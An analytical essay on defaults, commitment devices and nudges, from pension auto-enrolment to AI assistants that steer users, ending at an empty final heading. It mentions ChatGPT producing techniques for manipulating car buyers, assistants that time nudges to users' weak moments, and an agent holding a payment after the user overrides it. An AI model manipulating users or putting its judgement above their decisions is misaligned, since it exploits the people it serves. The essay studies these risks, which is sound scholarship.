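# Defaults and Commitment Devices: Which Kinds of AI Influence Respect the User's Agency

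## Defaults, commitment devices and what an assistant adds

A personal AI assistant is a program that converses with its user in ordinary language and carries out tasks such as paying bills, booking appointments and moving money between accounts. Its design influences what the user does. It can preset a choice, so that something happens unless the user objects. It can hold the user to a promise, for instance by keeping a deposit locked until the user reaches a goal. It can also influence a decision through what it tells the user and when.

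Defaults and commitment devices are much older than AI. Economists and psychologists have studied them for decades, mostly among employees with workplace pensions and people trying to save money or quit smoking. Most of the concepts below come from that research, as does the evidence that both techniques sometimes fail the people they are meant to help.

### Defaults and nudges

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. The standard example is the 401(k), an American workplace pension into which employees pay a share of their wages. Traditionally, new employees had to sign up. Under automatic enrolment, the employer signs everybody up at a preset rate, usually between 3 and 6 percent of gross pay, and anyone may change the rate or leave (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024, *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*). Employees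 have the same options either way, and only the result of doing nothing changes. Even so, participation among recent hires at one large corporation rose from 37 to 86 percent under automatic enrolment. An employer can also avoid setting a default by using "active choice", which requires every employee to name a contribution rate by a deadline.

Nudges are a wider category. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that predictably alters choices without forbidding any option or much changing how expensive or difficult it is to choose. The term comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *Misconceptions about nudges*, Sunstein (2018) counts reminders, warnings and satellite navigation as nudges, but not taxes, subsidies or fines. A default is a nudge only while it remains easy to refuse. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan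 and colleagues, 2019) reports that Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement. The default stayed the same, but the later version is much harder to call a nudge. Sunstein also claims that nudges always respect human agency, which is much of what is in dispute.

### Commitment devices and present bias

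A commitment device is an arrangement people enter to make it harder for themselves to backslide later, or to penalize themselves if they do. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested one with a bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. Smokers opened an account that paid no interest and made deposits for six months, ideally with money they would have spent on cigarettes. The bank then tested their urine for nicotine. Smokers who passed got all their money back, while those who failed or did not take the test lost the whole balance to charity. The average client deposited 550 pesos, which was then about 11 dollars, or roughly a fifth of a month's income. Of the smokers offered the contract, 11 percent signed, and 66 percent of those who signed failed to quit. A breach is a failure to do what such a contract requires, which triggers the penalty.

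That contract is a hard commitment because it uses money, and locks are hard commitments too. A soft commitment has only psychological consequences, as with a pledge. In *Commitment Contracts* (2009), Bryan, Karlan and Nelson give the example of a separate savings account labeled "Hawaiian Vacation". They observe that economic theory explains soft commitments poorly, although people seem to use them more than hard ones. They also point out that the terms of an arrangement do not show whether it is a commitment device. One person buys a long gym membership to force herself to go, while another buys it because it is cheaper per visit. They differ only in motive, so a bank or a piece of software cannot distinguish them from the purchase alone.

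The usual explanation for why people want fewer options, or a penalty for failing, is present bias, which means giving extra weight to immediate costs and benefits. Bryan and colleagues describe a survey in which microfinance clients in the Philippines said whether they would prefer 200 pesos now or 250 in a month, and whether they would prefer 200 pesos in six months or 250 in seven. The wait is a month in both cases, so a consistent person should answer both questions the same way, but 28 percent were more patient in the second choice than in the first.

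Economists model this with a number, β, by which a person multiplies the value of everything in the future. A β of 1 means no bias, and a lower β means more bias. If β is 0.7, and we ignore ordinary discounting, 250 pesos next month count as 175 today, so the person takes the 200 now. When both sums are in the future, they count as 140 and 175, so the person would rather wait for the larger one. The survey does not prove that people think this way. The economist Ariel Rubinstein has suggested instead that six and seven months look alike, so people compare the money, whereas now and next month look different. Still, present bias is the working assumption of most research on commitment.

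People also differ in how well they know their own bias. Suppose filling in a pension form is 10 units of bother for an employee whichever day she does it, each day of delay loses her 1 unit of savings, and her β is 0.8. Filling it in today means a loss of 10. Filling it in tomorrow means a total loss of 11, but today she weighs that as only 0.8 × 11 = 8.8, so she puts it off.

- If she is naive, and believes her β is 1, she sincerely expects to do it tomorrow. Tomorrow the sum comes out the same. After a fortnight the delay has cost her more than the form would have.
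- If she is sophisticated, and knows her β, she can see that tomorrow's self will be tempted too. A delay of three days would feel like 0.8 × 13 = 10.4, which is worse than getting it over with, so she waits two days at most.
- If she is partially naive, she knows she has the bias but underestimates it. Say she puts her β at 0.95. She predicts that tomorrow she will weigh 10 against 0.95 × 11 = 10.45 and fill in the form. So she waits, and does so again every day, exactly like the naive employee.

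Rabin and O'Donoghue's *Doing It Now or Later* shows that, in general, when the burden of a task is immediate, a small present bias can severely harm only naive people. Real employees often resemble the ones in the example. In a 2001 survey that Beshears and colleagues ran at a large American employer, 68 percent felt they were saving too little and 24 percent planned to save more in the near future, but only 3 percent did. Commitment devices may not help naive people, because a completely naive person sees no need for one, and a partially naive person may choose a penalty too weak to make her follow through.

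Present bias does not settle whether a person's earlier or later judgement should prevail. Bryan and colleagues imagine a runner who, before setting out on a ten-mile run, signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks. If she was right about the value of the run when she signed, the contract helps her. But by mile six she may know something about the pain that she had forgotten or never knew when she signed, and then the contract enforces her worse judgement. Her choices alone do not show which judgement was better.

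### Why people stay with defaults

Defaults raise a similar puzzle. Suppose an employee would gain 300 dollars by switching from the default contribution rate to a better one, but doesn't switch. She behaves as if switching would cost her at least 300 dollars. Goldin and Reck (2020, *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*) call this the as-if cost, γ, and ask what share of it, π, she would really bear if she switched. If π is 1, she is right to stay and the default has served her, but if π is 0, staying is a mistake. Each proposed explanation of why people stick with defaults implies its own value of π, so whether a default respects the person who follows it depends partly on the psychology.

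One reason people stay with a default is effort. Working out how much to save is hard, and a person who keeps the default to avoid that work is making a sensible choice, so π is 1. Another reason is delay. Goldin and Reck show that π equals β for a present-biased person who correctly foresees her own behaviour. If β is 0.8, a form that is 100 dollars' worth of bother deters her as if it were 125 dollars' worth. A completely naive person who postpones forever may look as though she faces an enormous burden, but none of that apparent burden counts, and the same is true of a person who never thought about the matter.

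Another explanation for default effects is that people may take the preset option as implied advice from whoever set it. *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, which reports four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving, concludes that default effects arise partly because the choice of default can reveal a policymaker's attitude. A default that works this way does engage the person's judgement, since following trusted advice is a reasonable way to decide. But the advice may be poor, or the default may not be intended as advice. *The Effect of Default Options on Retirement Savings*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that when an employer pays its matching contribution in company stock, workers also put more of their own contributions into company stock. The employer may have had its own reasons for paying in stock, unrelated to what is best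 for workers.

The default can also serve as a reference point. People come to see it as something they already have, so they count what they would give up by switching as a loss, and losses weigh more heavily than equal gains. Economists disagree about whether this reluctance to switch should count when assessing a person's welfare. It presumably should if the employee would go on missing the old option, but there seems to be little reason to count a feeling that would fade within a week of switching.

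Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 sets of data covering 73,675 people. In the studies where people chose yes or no, making an option the default raised the share who took it by 27 percentage points on average. The effects varied widely, with 46 clearly positive, ten not statistically significant and two in which the default backfired. To find out which of these mechanisms matters in practice, two trained raters scored each study for how much its design used ease, advice and a reference point. Defaults worked better where the design implied advice or set a reference point, while ease made no detectable difference. Jachimowicz and colleagues warn that the result for ease deserves little weight, because the ratings were rough and the experiments hardly varied how difficult it was to refuse the default.

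*Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) reports a more direct test, run at Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator. An open lottery assigned 949 employees a default savings contribution of either zero or 5 percent of salary. The 5 percent default raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as a 50 percent match on employees' contributions. Because the lottery was open, employees had no reason to read their default as advice. They could switch by calling, emailing or texting the personnel department, but text message reminders produced little switching.

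A financial consultation did get people to switch, especially the part that calculated how much an employee would save at different rates. Employees with more present bias were also more likely to keep the default the lottery had assigned them. Blumenstock and colleagues conclude that present bias and the mental effort of working out a plan lead people to procrastinate. Only 6 of 472 employees actively chose a rate of 5 percent, which makes it hard to read staying with the default as a considered preference. The experiment shows that a default can have a large effect without implied advice, but because it removed such advice by design, it cannot show how strong the advice is in an ordinary workplace. The account also ran for six months and was not a pension.

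Goldin and Reck prove that, unless everybody wants the same option, forcing people to choose is the best possible policy when π is low enough and the worst when π is high enough. γ can be inferred from records of what people chose, but π cannot. So most people staying with a default is not, by itself, evidence that it suits them.

### What changes when an assistant does the steering

A pension form is the same for every employee and rarely changes, and the employer learns almost nothing from a blank one, certainly not why the employee left it blank. An assistant differs in all these ways. *Nudging Using Autonomous Agents* (Nallur, Renaud and Gudkov, 2024) describes much of the difference, but it is a position paper whose running example is an invented savings app, so it covers what such systems could do and does not measure how well they do it.

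**It observes continuously.** A phone can log how often its owner checks social media, how quickly they answer messages, where they travel and what they buy. Software can estimate their mood from what they type.

**An assistant tailors its steering to one person.** People have different biases, so a single nudge misses many people. Tailoring could fix a weakness of pension defaults. Beshears and colleagues note that one preset contribution rate is particularly problematic where employees differ a lot, and an assistant could preset a rate that fits one user's rent and debts. But it could use the same information to choose the hour when that user is least likely to object.

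**An assistant can talk with the user.** It can state advice that a form can only imply, and the user can ask for the reasons and argue back. It could run the kind of calculation that got the Afghan employees to switch, at any hour and at almost no cost. But Nallur and colleagues point out that a conversational program can also adjust the speed and content of its replies to magnify a user's bias.

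**An assistant acts on the user's behalf.** Some electronic wallets already round up each payment and move the difference into savings. The user has no form to fill in and no deadline to meet, and the default applies again with every purchase.

**An assistant can change its methods from day to day.** Reinforcement learning, a technique in which a program tries out actions and repeats those that earn a reward, lets it test different nudges at different times and keep those that get a response. A nudge can get a response without benefiting the user, and the program is optimized for whatever its makers chose to reward.

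Nallur and colleagues write that a user lacks the agency to withdraw consent once the program adapts by itself. That seems too strong, since a user can still turn off an adaptive program if it has an off switch they can find. Their narrower worry about their savings app is harder to answer. Somebody who agreed to nudging once, perhaps because agreement was the default, may not know that they can withdraw their consent. And if the methods have changed since, it is unclear what they agreed to.

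### The question and four answers

Agency is a person's capacity to form goals, act on them and revise them. An assistant can influence a user by presetting a choice, holding the user to a promise, or choosing the wording and timing of what it says. Four views differ on which of these respect the user's agency, and under what conditions.

- Libertarian paternalism accepts steering people towards what they would judge best for themselves, provided they can easily refuse.
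- The self-binding view holds that steering respects agency only if it enforces a rule the person wrote or knowingly adopted.
- On the reasons view, influence respects agency only if it works through the person's own reasoning, and influence that bypasses or subverts their judgement is manipulation.
- For the non-domination view, what matters is who can change the steering, who answers for it and who profits from it.

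## The view that a default is acceptable if people can easily refuse it

*Libertarian Paternalism* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2003) defends steering people toward choices that would leave them better off, provided they remain free to choose otherwise. The name sounds contradictory because libertarians want people to choose for themselves and paternalists want to choose for them. The paper argues that somebody has usually arranged the options before anyone chooses, and might as well arrange them helpfully. Its example is the director of a company cafeteria who notices that the order of the food affects what customers take. She could pick the order she thinks would leave customers best off, pick one at random, or pick the one that would make them as obese as possible. The first policy, which might put fruit before desserts, is paternalistic, but the other two are hard to defend, and anyone who wants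 dessert can still have it.

Applied to a workplace pension, the argument has four steps.

1. Something must happen to an employee who never returns the form, and the employer has to decide what.
2. Neither answer is neutral. Enrolling her steers her into the plan, and not enrolling her steers her out of it. A contribution of zero looks like the absence of a policy only because it is familiar.
3. Since the employer will influence her either way, it should preset the option that she would judge best for herself.
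4. It should also keep refusal cheap, so that she can do something else if she disagrees.

Evidence from car insurance supports the second step. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) compares two states where drivers could switch away from the default policy. New Jersey's default was a cheap policy without the right to sue, while Pennsylvania's was a more expensive one with a full right to sue. About 20 percent of New Jersey drivers bought the full right, and 75 percent of Pennsylvania drivers kept it. Attitudes to lawsuits presumably don't differ enough between the two states to explain this gap.

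The argument also depends on people making mistakes, since a default doesn't help somebody who would have chosen well anyway. Thaler and Sunstein cite an experiment in which employees compared the likely retirement income from three unnamed portfolios. One was the employee's own, and the others matched the average and median choices of their colleagues. Only 20 percent preferred their own portfolio to the median one. This is evidence against the idea that people pick investments to suit themselves, though it doesn't show that their employer would pick better.

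Ideally, an employer would find the helpful default by weighing the costs and benefits of each option. Thaler and Sunstein guess that automatic enrolment would pass this test, because saving too little for retirement usually does more harm than saving too much, but they accept that it could hurt employees who are short of cash. Where nobody can calculate the costs and benefits, they suggest presetting what most people would choose if they had to, making everyone choose, or presetting the option that the fewest people opt out of. Asking what most people would choose is circular if the answer depends on the default. Counting opt-outs is not much better, since people also stay with defaults that few of them would choose, as in the Afghan experiment. Still, Sunstein and Thaler argue that workers who felt tricked into saving too much might take the trouble to opt out, so a low opt-out rate is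 some evidence in favour of the default.

### How much protection cheap refusal gives

Sunstein and Thaler rely on easy refusal to make their policy libertarian and to protect people from planners who are confused or have bad motives. They admit that there is no sharp line for how easy refusal must be. A law that fines drivers for not wearing seat belts is coercive, but it becomes less so as the expected fine approaches zero. They are willing to put a cafeteria's desserts in a separate place, so that diners must get up again to fetch one. They even suggest that an employer might require a waiting period, and perhaps a talk with an adviser, before an employee can leave the pension plan, which most people would not call easy.

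A more serious problem is that the option to refuse gives the least protection to the people whom defaults affect most. If a good default works because employees never get around to the form, they will stay with a bad one for the same reason. The naive employee who puts off ten units of bother every day will never refuse, even though she is free to. Making refusal easier helps her only if it becomes so easy that she stops postponing it. A personal assistant might manage that by asking her outright and accepting a one-word answer.

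### Better off in whose judgement?

In 2003 Thaler and Sunstein wanted to measure whether people were better off "as objectively as possible". In their 2008 book *Nudge*, they aimed instead to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) compares this standard to satellite navigation, which accepts the driver's destination and improves only the route. His easy case is Edna, a professor who thinks joining the pension plan is a terrific idea but hasn't done it when her university starts enrolling staff automatically. She favours joining both before and after she is enrolled, and there is no reason to think more information would change her mind.

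Those judgements can differ. Suppose Ruth earns $4,000 a month and owes money on a credit card that charges 20 percent interest a year. Her employer sets a default pension contribution of 6 percent and matches the first 3 percent dollar for dollar, but she doesn't know about the match.

- Asked beforehand, Ruth would contribute nothing until she had paid off the card.
- Asked a year later, she has got used to the smaller pay packet and enjoys watching the balance grow, so she approves of 6 percent.
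- With full information at the start, she would have chosen 3 percent. That is $120 a month, which her employer doubles. The next $120 attracts no match. At a 5 percent return it would earn $6 in a year, whereas paying off that much of the card would save her $24.

Sunstein chooses among these versions case by case. If people had a clear preference beforehand and the nudge doesn't change it, he relies on that preference. Relying on what they think afterwards is riskier, because the default may produce the approval that is supposed to justify it. In his example, Mary prefers whichever health plan her employer enrols her in, whether it is cheap and basic or expensive and comprehensive. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2022) discusses a related problem, in which a person approves of a nudge only because it led to an experience that changed her values. The full-information version avoids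 this, but somebody has to decide what Ruth would think if she knew everything, and it will probably be whoever sets the default.

Sunstein thinks that people with self-control problems are also fairly easy cases, since a smoker who wants to quit will usually welcome help. He asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70 percent agreed that they did. The economist Robert Sugden, in a 2018 reply, objects that the question covered every part of life and opened with the words "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge. He would rather count how many people use tools to restrain themselves. His example is a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, whose "panic button" lets gamblers lock themselves out for a fixed period. Gamblers used it to lock about 3,000 accounts a week. Even if every lock came from a different customer, that would be about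 6 percent of customers in a year. Many of the others may have had no problem, or may not have recognized it.

### Making people choose

An employer who can't tell what employees want could use active choice instead of guessing. Carroll and colleagues studied a large firm that replaced active choice with voluntary sign-up. According to a summary by Beshears and colleagues, participation three months after hiring was 28 percentage points higher under active choice, and voluntary sign-up took two and a half years to reach the same level. Many employees evidently wanted to join but were putting it off.

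Beshears and colleagues suggest active choice for workforces whose members differ widely. How much people procrastinate also matters, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the bother of filling in the form is a loss of 10 units to an employee, and staying at the wrong contribution rate is a loss of 100 units over her career. The table gives the average loss per employee.

| What employees want and do | Best available default | Active choice |
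|---|---|---|
| All want 6 percent | 0 | 10 |
| Half want 2 percent, half want 10, and they switch at once if the default is wrong | 5 | 10 |
| Half want 2 percent, half want 10, and they never get around to switching | 50 | 10 |

If everybody wants the same rate, making them all fill in a form wastes their time. If they want different rates but act promptly, a default still saves half of them from filling it in. Requiring an active choice is best when people want different rates and also procrastinate. This fits Goldin and Reck's result that forcing a choice is best when little of the apparent burden of switching is real.

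The example assumes that employees know which rate is right for them. Thaler and Sunstein point out that forced choices may be badly informed, and some people would rather not choose at all. In *Requiring Active Choosing Is A Form of Paternalism*, Sunstein (2014) argues that overriding that wish is usually paternalistic too, and suggests letting people opt out of choosing and take a default. A similar approach seems sensible for an AI assistant. If it asked about every payment and appointment, it might save its user little work, but it could ask about the decisions on which people differ most and preset the rest.

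### Defaults made for one person

If one default can't suit everybody, perhaps each person could have her own. In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) uses the term "choice engine" for a tool that recommends choices to a person based on information about her and her preferences. It need not use AI, but he is mainly interested in versions that do. He suggests enrolling each employee in the pension plan most likely to improve her well-being, given everything relevant that is known about her. He concedes that it might be hard to identify the right plan for, say, a risk-averse fifty-year-old with two children, but an engine could at least rule out many bad ones.

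He wants this because a uniform nudge can help the wrong people. He cites evidence that calorie labels have more effect on people with good self-control than on those who struggle with it. Automatic enrolment could similarly make no difference to employees who would have joined anyway, while trapping some who would be better off outside the plan. An average effect in the right direction can hide both problems. Calboli and Engelen likewise argue that AI could make nudges more respectful of people's own ends by identifying individual preferences and matching the technique to the person, but they doubt that governments can simply copy what companies have achieved with personalization.

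Not every choice engine is libertarian. Sunstein would not call an engine paternalistic if it only offers a menu. A moderately paternalistic engine might ask "are you sure?" and require several clicks before enrolling an employee in a high-fee plan, and a highly paternalistic one might forbid that plan. An assistant that nags the user enough before obeying can move from one of these kinds to another without removing any options.

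Sunstein also names several dangers. An engine may be coarse, for instance if it knows only a person's age and income. It may be biased, since there is evidence that language models share some human biases. And its designers may want the user's money or time. To illustrate the last danger, he asked ChatGPT for a guide to manipulating people into buying an expensive car, and it produced ten techniques, including showing much more expensive cars first and quoting the monthly payment instead of the price. Sunstein and Bar-Gill (2026), in *Algorithmic Harm*, add that unsophisticated consumers are especially vulnerable, and that personalization accounts for much of both the benefit and the harm.

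Sunstein therefore wants legal safeguards as well as easy refusal. He would update consumer protection law and consider restricting hidden fees and "dominated" options, which are worse than some alternative whatever the buyer wants. These safeguards matter because a user can hardly refuse bad advice that she has no reason to doubt. *Liberal AI* (Sunstein 2026) still defends choice engines but warns that illiberal AI already exists. A critic writing in the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* thinks the greatest danger of a choice engine is that it works. One reason to worry is that a user whose defaults are nearly always right will probably stop checking them, and so won't notice when she should refuse, even if refusing is as easy as ever.

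The proposal for SocrAI, a moral-advice assistant, sets stricter conditions. SocrAI would question its users, as Socrates did, instead of telling them what is right. It might point out that a new opinion contradicts an old one, or show a coloured light when the user is too tired or hungry to think well. Its proponents accept such nudges only if they serve no values foreign to the user, an attentive user could see what they are for, and she could easily resist them. They want her to doubt more, but they reject subtle wording that pushes her towards doubt, because she would notice it too late. These conditions are good, but Thaler and Sunstein's second step undermines the claim that SocrAI would be neutral. It has to phrase its questions somehow, and a designer who wants users to be consistent and rigorous is already steering them.

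### Does having to choose a default justify steering?

Thaler and Sunstein argue that because an employer cannot avoid influencing its employees, it may try to influence them. One can accept the premise without accepting the conclusion. Passengers on a crowded train can't avoid pressing against each other, but that doesn't entitle them to push. An employer that leaves the contribution rate at zero because the payroll software was set that way isn't trying to influence anyone, whereas one that sets it at 6 percent to make people save more is treating their behaviour as something to manage.

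A defender of libertarian paternalism can reply that an employer who knows what the default does is no longer innocent. Once a cafeteria director has learned how the order of the food affects what people choose, she can't leave the desserts at the front without knowing that they will eat more of them. And a customer who takes the fruit because it is nearest has the same control over her lunch whether it was put there by design or by chance.

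The reply seems right about defaults but covers little else. Thaler and Sunstein recognize this and separately discuss some policies that go "beyond the inevitable", such as moving the desserts out of reach, or Save More Tomorrow, a scheme that raises an employee's pension contribution with each pay rise. Such policies need another justification, and Save More Tomorrow has one because employees sign up for it themselves.

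Many of the new ways an assistant can influence a user are avoidable. An assistant that manages a user's money has to do something with her spare cash when she gives no instructions, but it doesn't have to estimate her mood or bring up savings at the hour when she is most likely to agree. A company that builds in those features can't defend them by saying that some influence was inevitable.

### Is there a settled preference to serve?

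Behavioural economists often try to infer what people really want from what they would choose if they made no mistakes. In a 2016 critique, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden called this "preference purification". The method assumes that each person has an inner rational chooser with stable preferences, which forgetfulness or bias prevents from taking effect. Sugden argues that psychology gives no grounds for believing this inner chooser exists.

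Sugden borrows one of Sunstein's examples, in which a patient agrees to an operation after his doctor recommends it and stresses what he stands to lose without it. Sugden adds that, shortly before surgery, the patient reads a website that stresses the risks instead and wishes he had refused, though he need not have learned any new facts. If the patient's judgement depends on the presentation, the doctor can't use that judgement to decide how to present the choice. Correcting the patient's mistakes wouldn't help either, because neither judgement has to involve one.

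Sunstein and Thaler had conceded much of this in 2003, when they wrote that, across a range of saving rates, employees' preferences "as such, do not exist". This is a good reply to the claim that the employer should simply give people what they want. But it also undermines the third step of their own argument, because a default of 7 percent can't serve an employee's preference if the employee has no view about whether 4 percent is better than 7.

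Sunstein answers that plenty of people are like Edna and have a goal that the default helps them reach. For the others, he thinks the standard still excludes some options. Hardly anyone would be content to save 99 percent of their income, and if cafeteria customers dislike the salad, the new layout has failed. Among the options people would accept, he says planners must look directly at what improves people's welfare. This is a reasonable way to choose a pension default, but it gives up part of the view's appeal, because the employee's own judgement only rules out the extremes and the employer chooses among the remaining options by estimating her welfare.

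Personalizing defaults does not remove the difficulty, because an assistant infers its user's preferences partly from her past choices. If earlier defaults shaped those choices, it may mistake the old defaults for her wishes. Kops and Tsakas analyse a related problem mathematically in *Choice via AI*. Even if an AI's recommendations are consistent enough to reflect a single set of preferences, several sets may fit them equally well, so their consistency does not show that the preferences are the user's.

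An assistant can at least ask Ruth before presetting anything, which a pension form cannot do very well. It could first tell her about her employer's match and the interest on her card. Her answer would still depend partly on how the assistant worded the question, but she would know the figures and could check them.

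## The view that only rules the user wrote may bind the user

An employer that presets a contribution rate has to guess what its employees would want. Under the self-binding view, an assistant avoids such guesses because it may steer its user only to enforce a rule that she wrote or knowingly adopted. This permits Save More Tomorrow, which employees choose to join, but rules out automatic enrolment, even for Edna, who wishes to join the pension plan but never asked anyone to act on that wish. The view is stricter than libertarian paternalism about who may start the steering, but it allows the steering to be harder to resist. Thaler and Sunstein want refusing to stay easy, whereas somebody who makes a rule for herself may want it to be hard to break.

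### A contest between present and later selves

A traveller who expects to want to watch a film tonight normally asks for a hotel room with a television. Some travellers with the same expectation ask for a room without one, and the economist Thomas Schelling (1982) writes in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* that he would even pay extra for such a room. Both kinds of traveller predict their later wish correctly, but the second kind wants to frustrate it.

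Schelling thinks that in cases like the second traveller's, a person behaves as if two people took turns running one body, each with strong opinions about what the other does. The two are never present together, so they can hardly bargain. Instead, one acts first and takes away the other's options, for instance by not keeping alcohol in the house. Economists usually assume that a single self weighs all the person's present and future wishes and divides her time and money fairly among them, but Schelling thinks no such self exists in these cases. He called the study of these manoeuvres "egonomics", and his examples go beyond present bias to include panic, rage, drowsiness and being unable to put down a novel. He thought the problem was common, observing in *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* (1980) that economists would lose a large fraction of literate adults if they excluded everybody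 who has it from their theory of the consumer.

The standard example is Ulysses, or Odysseus, whose ship must pass the Sirens. The sorceress Circe has warned him that their singing lures sailors onto the rocks. He wants to hear the song and survive, so he has his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore whatever he says. When he hears the singing he begs them to untie him, and they row on. In *Ulysses Revisited* (2009), the social theorist Jon Elster generalizes from this story. Elster says people bind themselves against passion, changes in their preferences and inconsistency over time by removing options, attaching penalties to them, delaying them, or keeping themselves from learning that the options exist.

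The best argument for helping people bind themselves is that freedom includes the freedom to do so. Nobody would lend to a borrower who could cancel the debt whenever she liked, so a law that lets her bind herself gives her more choices. But the law enforces only promises made to somebody else. A guest at a residential weight-loss clinic can agree to pay nothing if the staff let her leave early, but she can't authorize them to keep her there when she asks to go. Schelling considers this a gap in the law, though he doubts that filling it completely would be wise. He worries least about binding arrangements that don't need the government to enforce them. An assistant that handles a user's payments and messages could provide many of these. Dropping her rule as soon as she asks isn't neutral either, because it favors what she wants now over what she wanted when she made the rule.

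### Arranging one's own surroundings

Most self-binding is milder than being tied up or locked in a clinic. Reijula and Hertwig (2020), in *Self-Nudging and the Citizen Choice Architect*, propose teaching people how nudges work so that they can use them on themselves. A school cafeteria puts fruit at eye level, and someone can do the same at home. If she eats too much chocolate spread, she can keep it in the fridge, so that she has time to reconsider while it softens. She can also turn off notifications or stop her browser from opening on a social media site.

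These devices often rely on the same psychology as an employer's nudge. Diners in a cafeteria rarely know that somebody has moved the food, let alone why that changes what they eat, but a self-nudger has to understand both. Reijula and Hertwig compare her to Odysseus after Circe told him about his weakness and how to manage it. They conclude that self-nudging raises no worry about autonomy, since no outsider is arranging the choice. It also needn't be easy to reverse, because the person decides for herself how hard that should be.

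The argument works well for a jar of chocolate spread, but less well for an assistant that suggests the self-nudge, words it and carries it out. A user who accepts a suggested rule with one tap may understand it no better than the diner understands the cafeteria's layout. To have "knowingly adopted" the rule, she must at least be able to explain what it will do to her and why it is likely to work. Self-nudging also takes motivation, so the people who most need it may not use it. Reijula and Hertwig present their examples as untested illustrations.

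People can also self-nudge when they use AI. Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) worry in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* that long exchanges with a chatbot can gradually make users more confident and more willing to act without giving them better evidence. They suggest that users set rules for themselves before a conversation starts, such as consulting an independent source before any decision with consequences outside the chat, or waiting a minimum time before a high-stakes one. Users have to set these rules in advance because, on this account, they are unlikely to notice the drift while it is happening.

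### A written charter for an assistant

*Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?*, an MIT working paper by Michael Schrage, applies egonomics to AI agents, meaning programs that act on a person's behalf. Schrage thinks an agent can go wrong even if it never puts its own interests ahead of its employer's, which is the usual worry about agents, human or artificial. The employer wants different things at different times, so whenever she delegates something, the agent acts on what she wants at one time rather than another. Unless she has arranged otherwise, it acts on what she wanted when she typed her last instruction.

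He proposes three remedies. The first is a charter, a set of standing instructions that the user writes in advance. His sample charter for a chief financial officer tells the agent not to treat her latest instruction as automatically superior to commitments she made deliberately. The second is a log of each time she departs from the charter and how the decision turned out. The third is a pause, which he calls "Reflective Escrow". The agent finishes a consequential piece of work but withholds it until she changes an assumption, a criterion of success, a constraint or a trade-off in her request. Rewording alone doesn't count. Routine actions go through without a pause.

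In his main example, a finance chief has told her agent to flag any vendor renewal over 5 percent, presumably meaning a price rise, before accepting it. At 11pm she tells it to push one through anyway. The agent records that the renewal exceeds the threshold and that she has requested an override, and it tells her about the conflict without complying or refusing. Under the sample charter, it would also show her the earlier commitment, the relevant evidence and what the decision would cost. It would then ask her what had changed, rather than asking her to confirm.

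Suppose the contract is worth $400,000 a year and the vendor wants 8 percent more, or $32,000. If she answers that the new price includes technical support she would otherwise buy for $40,000, she has changed an assumption and has a good reason to go ahead. If she answers that she wants to go to bed, the log will show that nothing about the contract has changed.

This is a sensible way to treat a tired executive, but it may go beyond the rule she wrote. Her rule required the agent to flag the renewal and did not forbid her to approve it afterwards. One could argue that once the agent has flagged it and she has insisted, the agent has done everything she asked. To hold the renewal any longer, the agent has to infer that she wrote the rule to protect herself from late-night approvals, which may be right but is not stated in the rule.

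The agent also can't stay between complying and refusing for long, because by morning the company either has a renewed contract or it doesn't. If the agent holds the renewal, it has refused for one night. Letting it through makes a payment she can't take back, and the log only records it. The outcome when nobody settles the conflict is a default, and someone has to choose it. A user could choose it herself in the charter, but most users will probably start from a template, so the company that writes the template will choose for many of them.

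Schrage also wants the log to show how people's use of agents changes them. In his opening scene, a finance chief clears seventeen recommendations after midnight. A finance chief who revises one of the seventeen accepts about 94 percent of them, but Schrage acknowledges that an expert who trusts a good agent and somebody who has stopped paying attention could both have that acceptance rate. He predicts that people who use agents to avoid deliberating will drift away from their own plans while feeling satisfied and productive, but he has not tested this. He also grants that constantly deliberating about which version of oneself should act could crowd out much of what makes life worthwhile, so he would reserve the machinery for consequential decisions.

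### Tools that intervene in the moment

A charter covers only what its author foresaw. *Design Sketches* (2026), by the research group Forethought, describes software that could do more, called "angels-on-the-shoulder", which is meant to help people make decisions they would endorse on reflection.

A "guardian angel" would run all the time alongside a user's email, chat, documents and phone. It would look for signs that she was tired, hurried or agitated, or was about to do something risky, wasteful, unkind or contrary to her stated values. Depending on how serious the problem seemed, it might do nothing, show a small visual cue, ask a gentle question, give an explicit warning or, if the user had chosen this, alert somebody she trusts. One of the simplest versions would notice an angry tone in a draft email and offer to rewrite it, or schedule a second look after a cooling-off period.

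"Reflection scaffolding" would be slower and more like coaching. The program might read the user's journal and calendar, listen to voice notes, and agree with her on the kind of help she wanted. It would let her do most of the talking, ask questions, and push back when something seemed wrong. One aim is to help her separate what she wants from what she thinks she ought to want. It could then design small experiments with her and ask how they went. It should also recognize a mental health crisis and refer her to expert help.

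Forethought calls the sketches a rough research note and gives several warnings. Similar tools, which it calls "fallen angels", could constrain or manipulate people instead of helping them choose. Users may find a guardian angel paternalistic, and an unreliable one would annoy them. Coaching may appeal least to the people who would gain most from it, because they have to be open to change before they start. People can also endorse decisions that are bad for the world.

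On a strict version of this view, a program may hold any email a user writes to her brother after ten at night if she told it to, because it is enforcing her rule. It may not hold a message because it thinks the message is unkind and she will regret it, since it would then be acting on a prediction. Forethought wants a guardian angel to aim at what the user will endorse later, which is as risky as judging a default by what employees think of it once they have it. But an assistant that acts only on written rules will stay silent while its user sends a disastrous email at nine in the morning, when her rule doesn't apply. Asking her "Do you want to send this now?" seems a reasonable exception, because it doesn't enforce anything.

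### Which self should the assistant obey?

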